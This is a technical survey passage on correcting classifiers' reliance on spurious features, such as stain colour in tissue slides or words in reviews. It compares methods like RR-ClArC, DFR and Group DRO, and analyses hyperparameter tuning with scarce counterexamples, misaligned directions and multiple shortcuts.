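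| Starting point | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, all layers fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, only a new last layer trained | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

Pretraining helped the uncorrected classifier considerably but did not remove its reliance on colour. Training only a new last layer worked better than fine-tuning all of UNI, perhaps because fine-tuning lets the network strengthen its response to colour. The corrections improved UNI much less than they improved the ResNet-18. The table has no result for a direction penalty on UNI, so it is unclear whether RR-ClArC's large gain on the ResNet-18 would carry over.

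### Text classifiers trained without counterexamples

An older experiment on text also found that changing a pretrained model less can make it more robust. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They removed every negative review that contained "book" and every positive one that contained "movie", so each word predicted the label perfectly. In a second dataset, of online comments, every comment containing "people" was toxic.

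Fine-tuning changed how the model represented these words. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "disappointing" and "flawed", as if "movie" itself were a criticism. Chew and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the model close to its pretrained state. One of their penalties was

ordinary loss + λ × Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a weight in the language model and θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning. Another penalised changes in the representation of each word in the input. They also tried freezing the model and training only the final classifier, and prompt tuning, which trains a set of added vectors and leaves the original weights unchanged.

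The table gives accuracy first on data with the same correlation as the training data, then on ordinary texts that contain one of the spurious words. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training method | Reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 / 53.3 | 86.5 / 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 / 77.3 | 75.3 / 70.3 |
| Penalty on changed word representations | 92.9 / 85.7 | 78.9 / 73.4 |
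| Penalty on changed weights | 95.3 / 91.3 | 84.8 / 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 / 92.9 | 82.5 / 78.2 |
| DFR with 5% of the unbiased data | 93.6 / 83.1 | 86.3 / 75.0 |
| DFR with all the unbiased data | 93.4 / 88.9 | 85.9 / 78.0 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8 / 95.6 | 85.2 / 82.2 |

The penalty on changed weights raised accuracy on the ordinary texts by 38 points for reviews and 31 for comments, without training on any counterexamples. It did better than DFR, which used unbiased data to retrain the last layer. This suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the representation in ways that retraining the last layer could not fully repair. Kirichenko and colleagues found less damage on Waterbirds, where the network could still identify most birds with the backgrounds removed.

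These accuracies combine texts where the word predicts the right label with texts where it predicts the wrong one. Standard fine-tuning scored about 50%, which is what a classifier would score if it always followed the spurious word and the word were right about half the time. The other methods' accuracy on counterexamples alone could therefore also be lower than their accuracy in the table.

These penalties work without anyone naming the spurious feature or estimating its direction, which RR-ClArC requires. But they depend on a pretrained model that already represents the core feature well and has not learned the spurious link. They would not help a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, which would have nothing useful to preserve. The frozen model's lower accuracy shows that changing the pretrained model too little can also reduce accuracy.

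How a model represents words is not a reliable measure of its robustness, either. Chew and colleagues scored each word by how much the sentiment of its 100 nearest neighbours changed during fine-tuning. For "movie", the score was 67.4 with standard fine-tuning, 4.8 with the penalty on weights and 2.3 with the penalty on word representations. Yet the penalty on weights gave higher accuracy on ordinary reviews.

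### Counterexamples that do not represent their group

A small group can also mislead a classifier if its examples differ systematically from later ones. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extended Group DRO to allow for this. Group DRO prepares for changes in the proportions of the groups but assumes that the examples within each group stay the same. The new method also prepares for changes within groups:

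minimise over the network's weights: max over β of Σ_g β_g × average over group g of [max over z′ of loss(z′, y)]

Here β contains non-negative group weights that add up to one. For each example, z′ can be any vector within a distance ε_g of the activations that enter the last layer. The classifier therefore has to do well on the training example and on everything close to it. The distance is

ε_g = ε / √n_g

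where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and ε is a setting. The allowed change is therefore larger for smaller groups, like the correction that Sagawa and colleagues added to Group DRO. Jo and colleagues prove that this objective is an upper bound on the worst expected loss when the group proportions can change freely and the examples in each group can shift by up to ε_g.

This also helps with the problem that limited DFR. A memorised counterexample has almost no loss at its own position, but it can still have a substantial loss at z′ if the class boundary is nearby. The inner maximum adds approximately ε_g times the norm of the loss gradient, so it works like a gradient penalty that is stronger for small groups. However, it acts in every direction instead of only along the spurious one.

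To test the method, Jo and colleagues made the smallest group's training images unrepresentative of its test images in each dataset. For hair colour, no blond men in the training data wore glasses, but all those in the test data did. For coloured digits, they rotated the test images in one minority group by 90°. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the original split and then with the changed one, averaged over three runs. The PDE method begins with balanced groups and gradually adds the remaining data.

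| Method | Hair colour | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.3 / 60.6 | 73.3 / 42.9 |
| DFR | 80.7 / 50.3 | 59.8 / 28.0 |
| PDE | 91.0 / 56.3 | 72.6 / 65.3 |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | 90.4 / 72.1 | 73.6 / 71.8 |

On hair colour, the new method beat Group DRO by 12 points after the change, much more than the variation between runs. However, it still scored 18 points lower than on the original split. Its 6-point lead on the digits is less certain, because Group DRO's results varied by about 8 points between runs. On Waterbirds, where the training images showed waterfowl and the test images showed seabirds, it led by only 2 points.

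A deliberate split like this is harsher than ordinary sampling, but eight random examples can easily have the same gap. If one blond man in twenty wears glasses, there is a 66% chance that none of the eight does. A direction estimated from those eight images could be wrong for the same reason, unless another class has enough images to estimate it from instead.

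## Setting the penalty strength with few validation counterexamples

Users of RR-ClArC must choose a penalty strength λ, the layer to apply the penalty to, and when to stop training. No formula gives the right values, so the usual procedure is to train many versions of the network, score each on held-out validation images, and keep the highest-scoring one. With only two validation counterexamples per minority group, a score that depends on them is mostly luck, while selecting by ordinary accuracy favours networks that use the spurious feature.

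### Settings that do not carry over

Dreyer and colleagues tried penalty strengths λ from 50 to 10¹². For a ResNet-18, the best value was 5 × 10⁸ for the collars, 5 × 10⁹ for the X-rays and 10¹¹ for the skin lesions. Accuracy on images with the artifact rose with λ up to a point, after which the penalty lowered overall accuracy.

The best layer is just as hard to guess. When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC to the hair data, test accuracy was highest at layer 4 for the symmetric version and layer 6 for the asymmetric one, although gender was the spurious feature in both. Layer 1 was the worst choice for the symmetric data but helped slightly on the asymmetric data. With RR-ClArC, small changes to the settings sometimes changed accuracy drastically.

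The hyperparameter search is large. For P-ClArC, it covered 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to take the images, two ways of computing the vector and three ways of pooling, or up to 156 combinations. RR-ClArC adds the form of the penalty and its strength λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 10⁷. Choosing the number of epochs multiplies the candidates again.

### Why ordinary accuracy picks the shortcut

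Validation images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the spurious feature predicts their labels too. In the earlier linear example, ordinary accuracy is 97% without a penalty, 94% with λ = 1 and 86% with λ = 10, so this score favours no penalty. If majority examples and counterexamples get equal total weight, the figures are 56%, 78% and 84%, and λ = 10 scores best.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares methods that infer the groups in CelebA instead of using group labels. Many of them did worse than standard training when average validation accuracy determined the stopping point. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that methods that avoid group labels in training often still need them to compute the worst-group validation accuracy used for tuning.

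Delzer and Bender chose settings by average group accuracy, which removes the preference for the shortcut but makes the score depend on very few images. In the symmetric data, the four validation groups contain 98, 98, 2 and 2 images. Misclassifying one counterexample lowers the score by 12.5 points, as much as misclassifying 49 majority images. The uncorrected tissue network scored 75% on the validation images, about 20 points higher than on the test images.

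### How often the worse network wins

Suppose one network is right on 60% of the counterexamples in a group and another is right on 80%. Each classifies two validation counterexamples, and all errors are independent. The probabilities of getting none, one or both right are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36 for the worse network, and 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64 for the better one. Then:

- the worse network scores higher with probability 0.48 × 0.04 + 0.36 × (0.04 + 0.32) = 0.149;
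- the two tie with probability 0.16 × 0.04 + 0.48 × 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.390.

The worse network therefore does at least as well 54% of the time. The same calculation for larger validation groups gives:

| Validation counterexamples | Worse network scores higher | Tie | Worse network does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 39.0% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 11.9% | 22.4% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

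In practice the errors are not independent, because both networks start from the same original network and are given the same images. If the better network were right on every image that the worse one got right, the worse one could never score higher, but with two images they would still tie 64% of the time.

A large search makes matters worse, because every additional setting is another chance for a poor network to get a perfect score by chance. A network that is right on only 40% of counterexamples gets both validation images right 16% of the time. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 97%. Networks trained with similar settings tend to make similar errors, so the real figure is lower.

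*ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning across many groups, recommends tuning by overall loss when data are limited, because worst-group loss is too noisy. In its experiments, worst-group tuning worked well with 26,000 training points but could be unreliable with 260. Tuning by overall loss does not suit a strong spurious correlation, however, because the loss is stable but lower for the network that relies on the spurious feature.

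Cross-validation would make better use of the existing counterexamples. With five splits, each of the ten counterexamples in a minority group could serve once as a validation image, which would reduce the 54% to about 22% if the errors were independent. But it would require training the original network and every correction five times, because a network that has memorised a counterexample cannot be tested on it.

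### What changed when the labels changed

Delzer and Bender repeated their comparison using attribute labels from SpRAy, the clustering method described earlier, wherever those labels were good enough to use. The table shows average group accuracy on the test images, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's.

| Data | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
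| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Ovarian follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

RR-ClArC's results moved up or down by 6.5 points on average, compared with 3 to 4 points for the other methods. On the follicles, it ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

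On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did 7.2 points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. The two sets of labels differed for only three of the 1,000 images, so wrong labels cannot explain the gap. With the true labels, three versions of the network tied for the best validation score, and the 79.6% is the average of their test results. With SpRAy's labels, the version with the highest validation score happened to be the best on the test images too.

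For the smiling faces, the labels were much worse, but the search still produced a good network. Of the 20 versions with the highest validation scores, the twelfth did about as well on the test images as the best version with true labels. So the vector was good enough, and the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice. For the follicles, validation accuracy with SpRAy's labels was unrelated to test accuracy. Even with the true labels, some of the top 20 did worse than the uncorrected network, although the version with the highest validation score also did best on the test images.

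Delzer and Bender argue that label errors alone cannot explain RR-ClArC's instability, because P-ClArC uses the same kind of vector and varied less. However, P-ClArC lost 9 points on asymmetric Squares, which weakens the contrast. Delzer and Bender also suggest that Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they had fewer settings to tune, which gave fewer chances to select a network that scored well by luck.

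Having few validation counterexamples is a reason to fix some settings in advance. On the follicles with true labels, validation accuracy selected a P-ClArC network with a vector from a support vector machine, which scored 76.6% on the test images. A signal CAV with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%. Signal CAVs had already aligned better in the earlier measurements, so using them by default would have given a better result than the search.

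### Inferring groups does not add images

Some methods replace the attribute labels in the validation set with inferred groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) assigns validation images to clusters found in the training images and tunes on accuracy in the worst cluster. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also uses inferred groups to choose settings. On three image datasets, its best and worst settings differed by about 10, 16 and 25% in worst-group validation accuracy, though many settings came close to the best.

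Clustering saves labelling, but a validation set with two healthy purple images still has only two afterwards. When counterexamples are this scarce, a score that does not depend on them would be more useful.

### Measuring the remaining slope

Dreyer and colleagues report a score called TCAV for each corrected network. It is the share of images with the spurious feature for which a small step along h raises the output:

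TCAV = (number of these images with ∇ₐf(a(x)) · h > 0) / (number of these images)

A value near 1 means the feature consistently raises the output, a value near 0 means it consistently lowers the output, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The images can all come from majority groups, so computing the score requires no counterexamples.

However, TCAV counts only the sign of each slope. On the skin lesions, RR-ClArC brought VGG-16's score from 0.84 to 0.49, almost the ideal value, but the hidden message still lowered accuracy by 17.3 points. ResNet-18's score after correction was much further from ideal, at 0.76, but the message lowered its accuracy by only 7.3 points. Its average slope had fallen to about 1% of its original size, and most of the tiny remaining slopes were positive. If only a linear layer follows h, every image has the same slope, so the score is always 0 or 1 and doesn't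 measure the strength of the effect.

The average size of the slope avoids this problem, and Dreyer and colleagues report it too. But it is nearly the same quantity that the penalty reduces, so it would usually favour the largest λ, even past the turning point. It is also hard to compare between layers because their activations have different scales. Both scores use the same h as the penalty, so they miss any reliance on colour that h fails to capture. If h points partly towards cancer, the scores also improve when the network ignores cancer.

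### Using the teacher's judgement

CFKD trains on altered images labelled by a teacher and uses feedback accuracy to determine when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the class really changed. If recolouring the tissue is enough to change the network's prediction, the teacher disagrees and the score falls. The score approaches 1 as the network's predictions on altered images come to match the teacher's labels.

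The score can detect reliance on colour only if the generator can change colour convincingly. If it can't, it may change the tissue instead, and a biased network can score well. The teacher must also judge unusual images correctly. On the asymmetric tissue data, Delzer and Bender chose by feedback accuracy and still got lower worst-group accuracy than before the correction.

Tuning RR-ClArC this way would also take many judgements. Each candidate network needs its own altered images, because they depend on where that network changes its prediction. With four versions of each of 200 validation images, comparing 20 candidates would require 16,000 judgements.

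### Limiting the loss of ordinary accuracy

A simpler rule is to choose the largest λ that lowers ordinary validation accuracy by no more than a fixed amount. This uses all 200 validation images and rejects penalties strong enough to ruin the network.

The limit is hard to choose because giving up a useful shortcut lowers accuracy even when the correction works perfectly. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy as irreconcilable. In the linear example, a limit of five points allows λ = 1 but not λ = 10, so accuracy on counterexamples is 60% instead of 82%. In Dreyer and colleagues' X-ray experiments, a three-point limit on the loss of clean accuracy would have ruled out the corrected ResNet-18, which lost 4 points on clean images but gained 28 on brightened ones.

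A drop in ordinary accuracy also does not show which feature the network stopped using. The drop can be the same size whether that feature was colour or a sign of cancer. A small drop does not prove that the penalty worked either, since a penalty along an irrelevant direction hardly lowers accuracy.

### Editing the validation images

If someone can change the spurious feature in an image, they can turn majority images into counterexamples. Recolouring the 98 healthy pink validation images would give 98 healthy purple ones. With that many, the network that is right on 60% of counterexamples would match or beat the one that is right on 80% only about 0.1% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

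The score should be accuracy on the edited images, because counting how often the prediction changes would favour a network that predicts the same label for every image. The main risk is that the edit captures only part of the difference between the hospitals. If real purple slides are also slightly blurred, a network could ignore the recolouring and still identify the hospital from the blur. The edit can also leave traces that affect the prediction, and a feature such as gender is much harder to change than colour.

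Adding h to the activations is easier than editing images, but it has the same flaw as the slope scores, because it tests the network only along the direction the penalty already uses.

Roughly edited counterexamples may be good enough for comparing networks even when they are too poor for training. A network trained on them can learn to recognise traces of editing, but a comparison only requires that networks that do better on real counterexamples also do better on the edited ones.

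## What a penalty costs and when it fails

A penalty can work as intended and still lower accuracy, because a spurious feature does predict the label in data like the training data. In the linear example, an infinite penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points on the majority of examples and raised it by 70 on counterexamples, so overall accuracy improves only if more than about one in six future examples are counterexamples. In the tissue data, only one in fifty examples is a counterexample. Hospitals whose future slides resemble the training slides would therefore make more errors with the penalty. They might still prefer it, because the errors made without it fall mostly on the same few kinds of patient.

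### Ordinary regularisation can increase reliance

Ridge regularisation, the linear-model version of weight decay, adds r times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses its effect when the label depends only on the core feature and some noise. In this setting, a linear model with more examples than weights does not rely on the spurious feature on average, but adding the ridge term makes it do so.

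A case with two weights shows why. Suppose the core and spurious inputs both have variance 1 and a correlation of α, and the label equals the core input plus noise. With unlimited data, the weights are

- core: (1 + r − α²) / ((1 + r)² − α²)
- spurious: αr / ((1 + r)² − α²)

The table uses α = 0.96, the correlation between colour and diagnosis in the tissue data.

| Ridge strength r | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
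|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Two weights of 0.5 make a shorter vector than one weight of 1, so the ridge term favours sharing the weight between inputs that nearly agree. As r increases, the spurious weight peaks at r = √(1 − α²), or 0.28, and then falls, but only because all the weights shrink. A classifier's predictions depend on the ratio of the spurious weight to the genuine one, which keeps rising with r.

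With limited data, some ridge regularisation usually lowers the test loss by reducing the effect of noise. The paper proves that, under some conditions, the ridge strength with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases with ridge strength. Tuning weight decay on ordinary validation data can therefore increase that reliance. Leaving out the ridge term does not necessarily help either, because a very wide model with a fixed random hidden layer makes almost the same predictions as a linear model with a positive ridge strength r, even if its own ridge strength is zero.

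These theorems concern regression, but they fit the earlier result on Waterbirds, where much stronger weight decay lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training.

### Some groups lose more than others

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained two versions of a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick. One version also received a label for whether the person wears earrings. The other did not, although earrings may still be visible in the photographs. The table shows accuracy averaged over 50 runs.

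| Group | Share of the data | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the label cost only one point overall, but people wearing both lost 11 points and people wearing only earrings gained 26.

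Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can also increase error when the core features are noiseless and determine the label exactly, if there are fewer training examples than features. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the shortest weight vector that fits the example is (2, 0, 0). With s, the shortest one puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Because s contains 2z₂ − 2z₃, this model in effect gives z₂ its correct weight of 2 but z₃ a weight of −2. Removing s therefore increases the error for groups that differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for groups that differ mainly in z₃.

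The proposed remedy is self-training. The network that uses the spurious label labels 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a second network trains on these and the original examples without using the spurious label. This recovered most of the overall loss on the faces but had little effect on a set of toxic comments. It would be risky for the tissue images, because the biased network would misdiagnose most of the counterexamples in at least one group, and the second network would learn from those mistakes.

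### A direction that is 30 degrees off

An inaccurate direction can move errors from one group to another. In the linear example, the true spurious direction is (0, 1). Suppose the estimate is h = (0.5, 0.87), tilted 30° towards the core input. An infinite penalty forces h · w to zero, so the weights must be proportional to (0.87, −0.5), and the model uses the spurious feature in reverse.

When the spurious feature agrees with the class, the average score for the correct class is 0.87 − 0.5 = 0.37. The standard deviation is √(0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.90, so the accuracy is Φ(0.41), or 66%. On counterexamples, the average score is 1.37 and the accuracy is 94%. If h tilts the other way, the weights are proportional to (0.87, 0.5) and the two accuracies swap.

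The estimate can also tilt towards an input unrelated to the class. Suppose a third input is pure noise with variance 0.25, and h = (0, 0.87, 0.5). The model can then keep a positive weight on the spurious input and cancel its contribution to h · w with a negative weight on the noise. This makes the penalty zero, and the only drawback is a noisier score.

| Direction used with an infinite penalty | Accuracy when s = y | Accuracy on counterexamples |
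|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84% | 84% |
| 30° towards the core input | 66% | 94% |
| 30° away from the core input | 94% | 66% |
| 30° towards unrelated noise | 92% | 53% |

When the direction is estimated from a handful of images, the most likely error is noise. In the earlier illustration, the expected error for eight images was a tilt of 58°. With that tilt, accuracy on counterexamples would be only 23%, compared with 14% without a penalty. RR-ClArC did far better on the symmetric tissue images, perhaps because the network could not cancel the penalty as easily.

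If the direction tilts towards the core input, a weaker penalty can compensate. With λ of about 5, the spurious weight is exactly zero and accuracy is 84% in every group. Only a stronger penalty makes the weight negative. This is one way to produce the turning point that Dreyer and colleagues observed. They expected strong penalties to do harm when the direction is misaligned. If the direction tilts away from the core input, no value of λ brings the spurious weight to zero, so the only solution is a better direction.

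### Core and spurious features that overlap

Ignoring the colour direction can discard useful information even when that direction is known exactly. Suppose colour shifts the activations by d and cancer shifts them by c, at an angle φ to each other. A linear score that ignores colour cannot change along d, so it can use only the part of c perpendicular to d, which has length |c| sin φ. If every activation has independent noise of variance 1 and |c| = 2, the best accuracy without colour is Φ(sin φ), which is 84% when the shifts are perpendicular, 76% at 45° and 69% at 30°. Better estimation cannot recover the lost accuracy, because the loss comes from how the network represents the two features.

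*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a small effect of this kind on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious. Resetting the activations corrected the background's influence slightly more completely than the object's. The paper attributes this difference to objects interacting more strongly with the surrounding car and scene features.

Penalising only the affected class limits the damage to other classes but does not help the affected class. Another option is to keep training the earlier layers, as SCER does, so that the network can represent the features separately.

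### Probes that pick up the core feature

Many removal methods find the direction to remove by training a probe, a classifier that detects the spurious feature from the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use core features even when it could detect the spurious feature without them. Their theorem covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. It assumes that separate activations represent the core and spurious features, and that those representing the spurious feature are enough to detect it perfectly.

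Suppose one activation represents colour and another represents cancer. The majority images lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the few counterexamples happen to have a stronger colour, at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A colour probe that uses only the first activation has a margin of 1. Tilting it 45° towards cancer increases the margin to 1.41, so training selects the tilted probe, although both classify every image correctly.

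One experiment applied null-space projection to text classifiers that did not use the spurious feature, because they had been trained on data where it never varied. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. Null-space projection trains a linear probe for the feature, deletes the probe's direction from the activations and repeats the process. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%). On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature was negation, accuracy also fell to chance unless negation and the label were uncorrelated.

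Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic task with 80% agreement, changing the spurious feature altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to drop, more than in the original classifier. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained to make a probe fail, also made a clean classifier rely on the spurious feature.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other probe-based methods fail in the same way, but they did not test gradient penalties. The argument applies most directly to RR-ClArC when its direction comes from a support vector machine. Using a difference of means within one class avoids the problem, and Kumar and colleagues likewise train their clean probes on examples with a single class label.

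Their check on a clean classifier would be useful for any penalty, but it is hard to do when counterexamples are scarce. For the symmetric tissue data, someone would have to train the clean classifier on images of one colour, but only eight of the pink training images show cancer.

### When two features always agree

If colour and diagnosis agree in every training image, the data cannot show which feature is core. The coloured digits used by He and colleagues are a simple example. The same images and labels could be used to train either digit or colour recognition, so a method that picked the right feature for one task would be wrong for the other.

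When α = 1, both weights in the ridge formulas equal 1/(2 + r), so even a tiny ridge term divides the weight equally between the two features. Without the term, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well.

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2022) define a non-spurious representation as one whose features are sufficient causes of the label. They measure this with the probability of sufficiency, the probability that introducing the feature would produce the label in a case that had neither. Dyeing healthy tissue purple would not give the patient cancer, so colour has a low probability of sufficiency. This probability concerns what would happen after a change, and Wang and Jordan point out that it can be determined from observed data only under further assumptions.

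Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, states that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain predictive. The choice between them therefore has to rest on outside knowledge, and validation images with the same perfect correlation would not reveal a wrong choice.

The direction also has to come from somewhere else, because no class contains both colours. It could come from edited images, slides of other tissue from the same two laboratories, or features in the network that a person can recognise, as in SHIFT.

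The problem is smaller when counterexamples are missing from only one class. If healthy images come in both colours but all cancerous images are purple, colour alone cannot explain the labels, but the data still fit two rules. Under the first, tissue is cancerous if it shows signs of a tumour, and under the second, it must also be purple. The rules give different answers only for pink tissue with signs of a tumour, which the training set does not contain. A penalty along the colour direction found in the healthy images favours the first rule, provided that the direction is the same in cancerous tissue.

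### Correcting one shortcut when there are several

Correcting one spurious feature can increase errors caused by another. Li and colleagues documented this in 2023 and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p, that amount is log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the visible signs of cancer agree with the diagnosis in 90% of images, colour in 98%, and blur from one hospital's scanner in 95%. Their contributions are 2.2, 3.9 and 2.9. When the signs of cancer and the blur point to the right class but colour does not, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 3.9 = 1.2, so the model classifies the image correctly. If its reliance on blur is removed, the total falls to 2.2 − 3.9 = −1.7 and the model misclassifies the image, because it still relies on colour as much as before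 and blur no longer offsets the error.

Even in the worst case, when both colour and blur mislead, the total rises from −4.6 to −1.7. In this model, correcting more features never lowers worst-group accuracy, and every group is correct once the core feature's contribution exceeds the sum of the uncorrected ones. Correcting the strongest shortcuts first is therefore the quickest way to reach that point. Here, removing colour alone would leave the core feature's 2.2 against blur's 2.9, so both shortcuts need correction.

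Alavi tested these predictions by editing training images rather than penalising a direction, but in the linear model both methods reduce the weight on the corrected feature to zero. One test used a version of Waterbirds with a misleading background and a misleading watermark. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Features corrected | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
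|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The effect was larger when the core feature was weak. In photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the four uncorrected shortcuts were misleading. Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory, proofs and experiments, so independent replication would strengthen this evidence.

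Mistakes in the correction also do more harm when another shortcut is left uncorrected. In some of the edited Waterbirds images, Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label. With only the background corrected, doing this in 5% of the images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts corrected, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% when 10% of the images had the wrong bird. A penalty direction that contains some of the core feature could do similar harm when another shortcut is available.

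Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen when two spurious features overlap in the training data, because the model splits weight between them and, when one is removed, the other takes over some of its share. In their lipstick experiment, they gave the network labels for hair colour and earrings, then removed the hair colour label. Accuracy when the earrings label could take its most harmful value fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for correcting several shortcuts in transformers, similarly suggests that a weak shortcut can reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the interaction for future work.

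If all the shortcuts are known, the penalty can add up the squared slopes along their directions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a model may start relying on unknown shortcuts after a correction, and that tests for known shortcuts would not detect this. Counting changed predictions can miss even a known shortcut if others outweigh it. In the test with eight shortcuts, this count detected none in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the score detected all eight.

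### Features spread over many directions

A single spurious feature can cause similar problems if the network represents it in several ways. Suppose gender appears through k cues, such as hair length or make-up, which shift the activations by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. If the cues are equally common, the cosine between the average shift and each cue's shift is 1/√k, so with four cues the angle is 60°. A penalty along the average direction can be zero while the score rises with one cue and falls with another, so the network can still respond to gender in individual photographs.

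RR-ClArC's small gains on the hair data are consistent with this, as are the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from their profession classifier. Penalising more directions would cover more of the feature, but each direction needs enough examples to estimate it and can overlap with the core feature. Null-space projection is an extreme case of this overlap, since it kept deleting directions until some classifiers did no better than chance.
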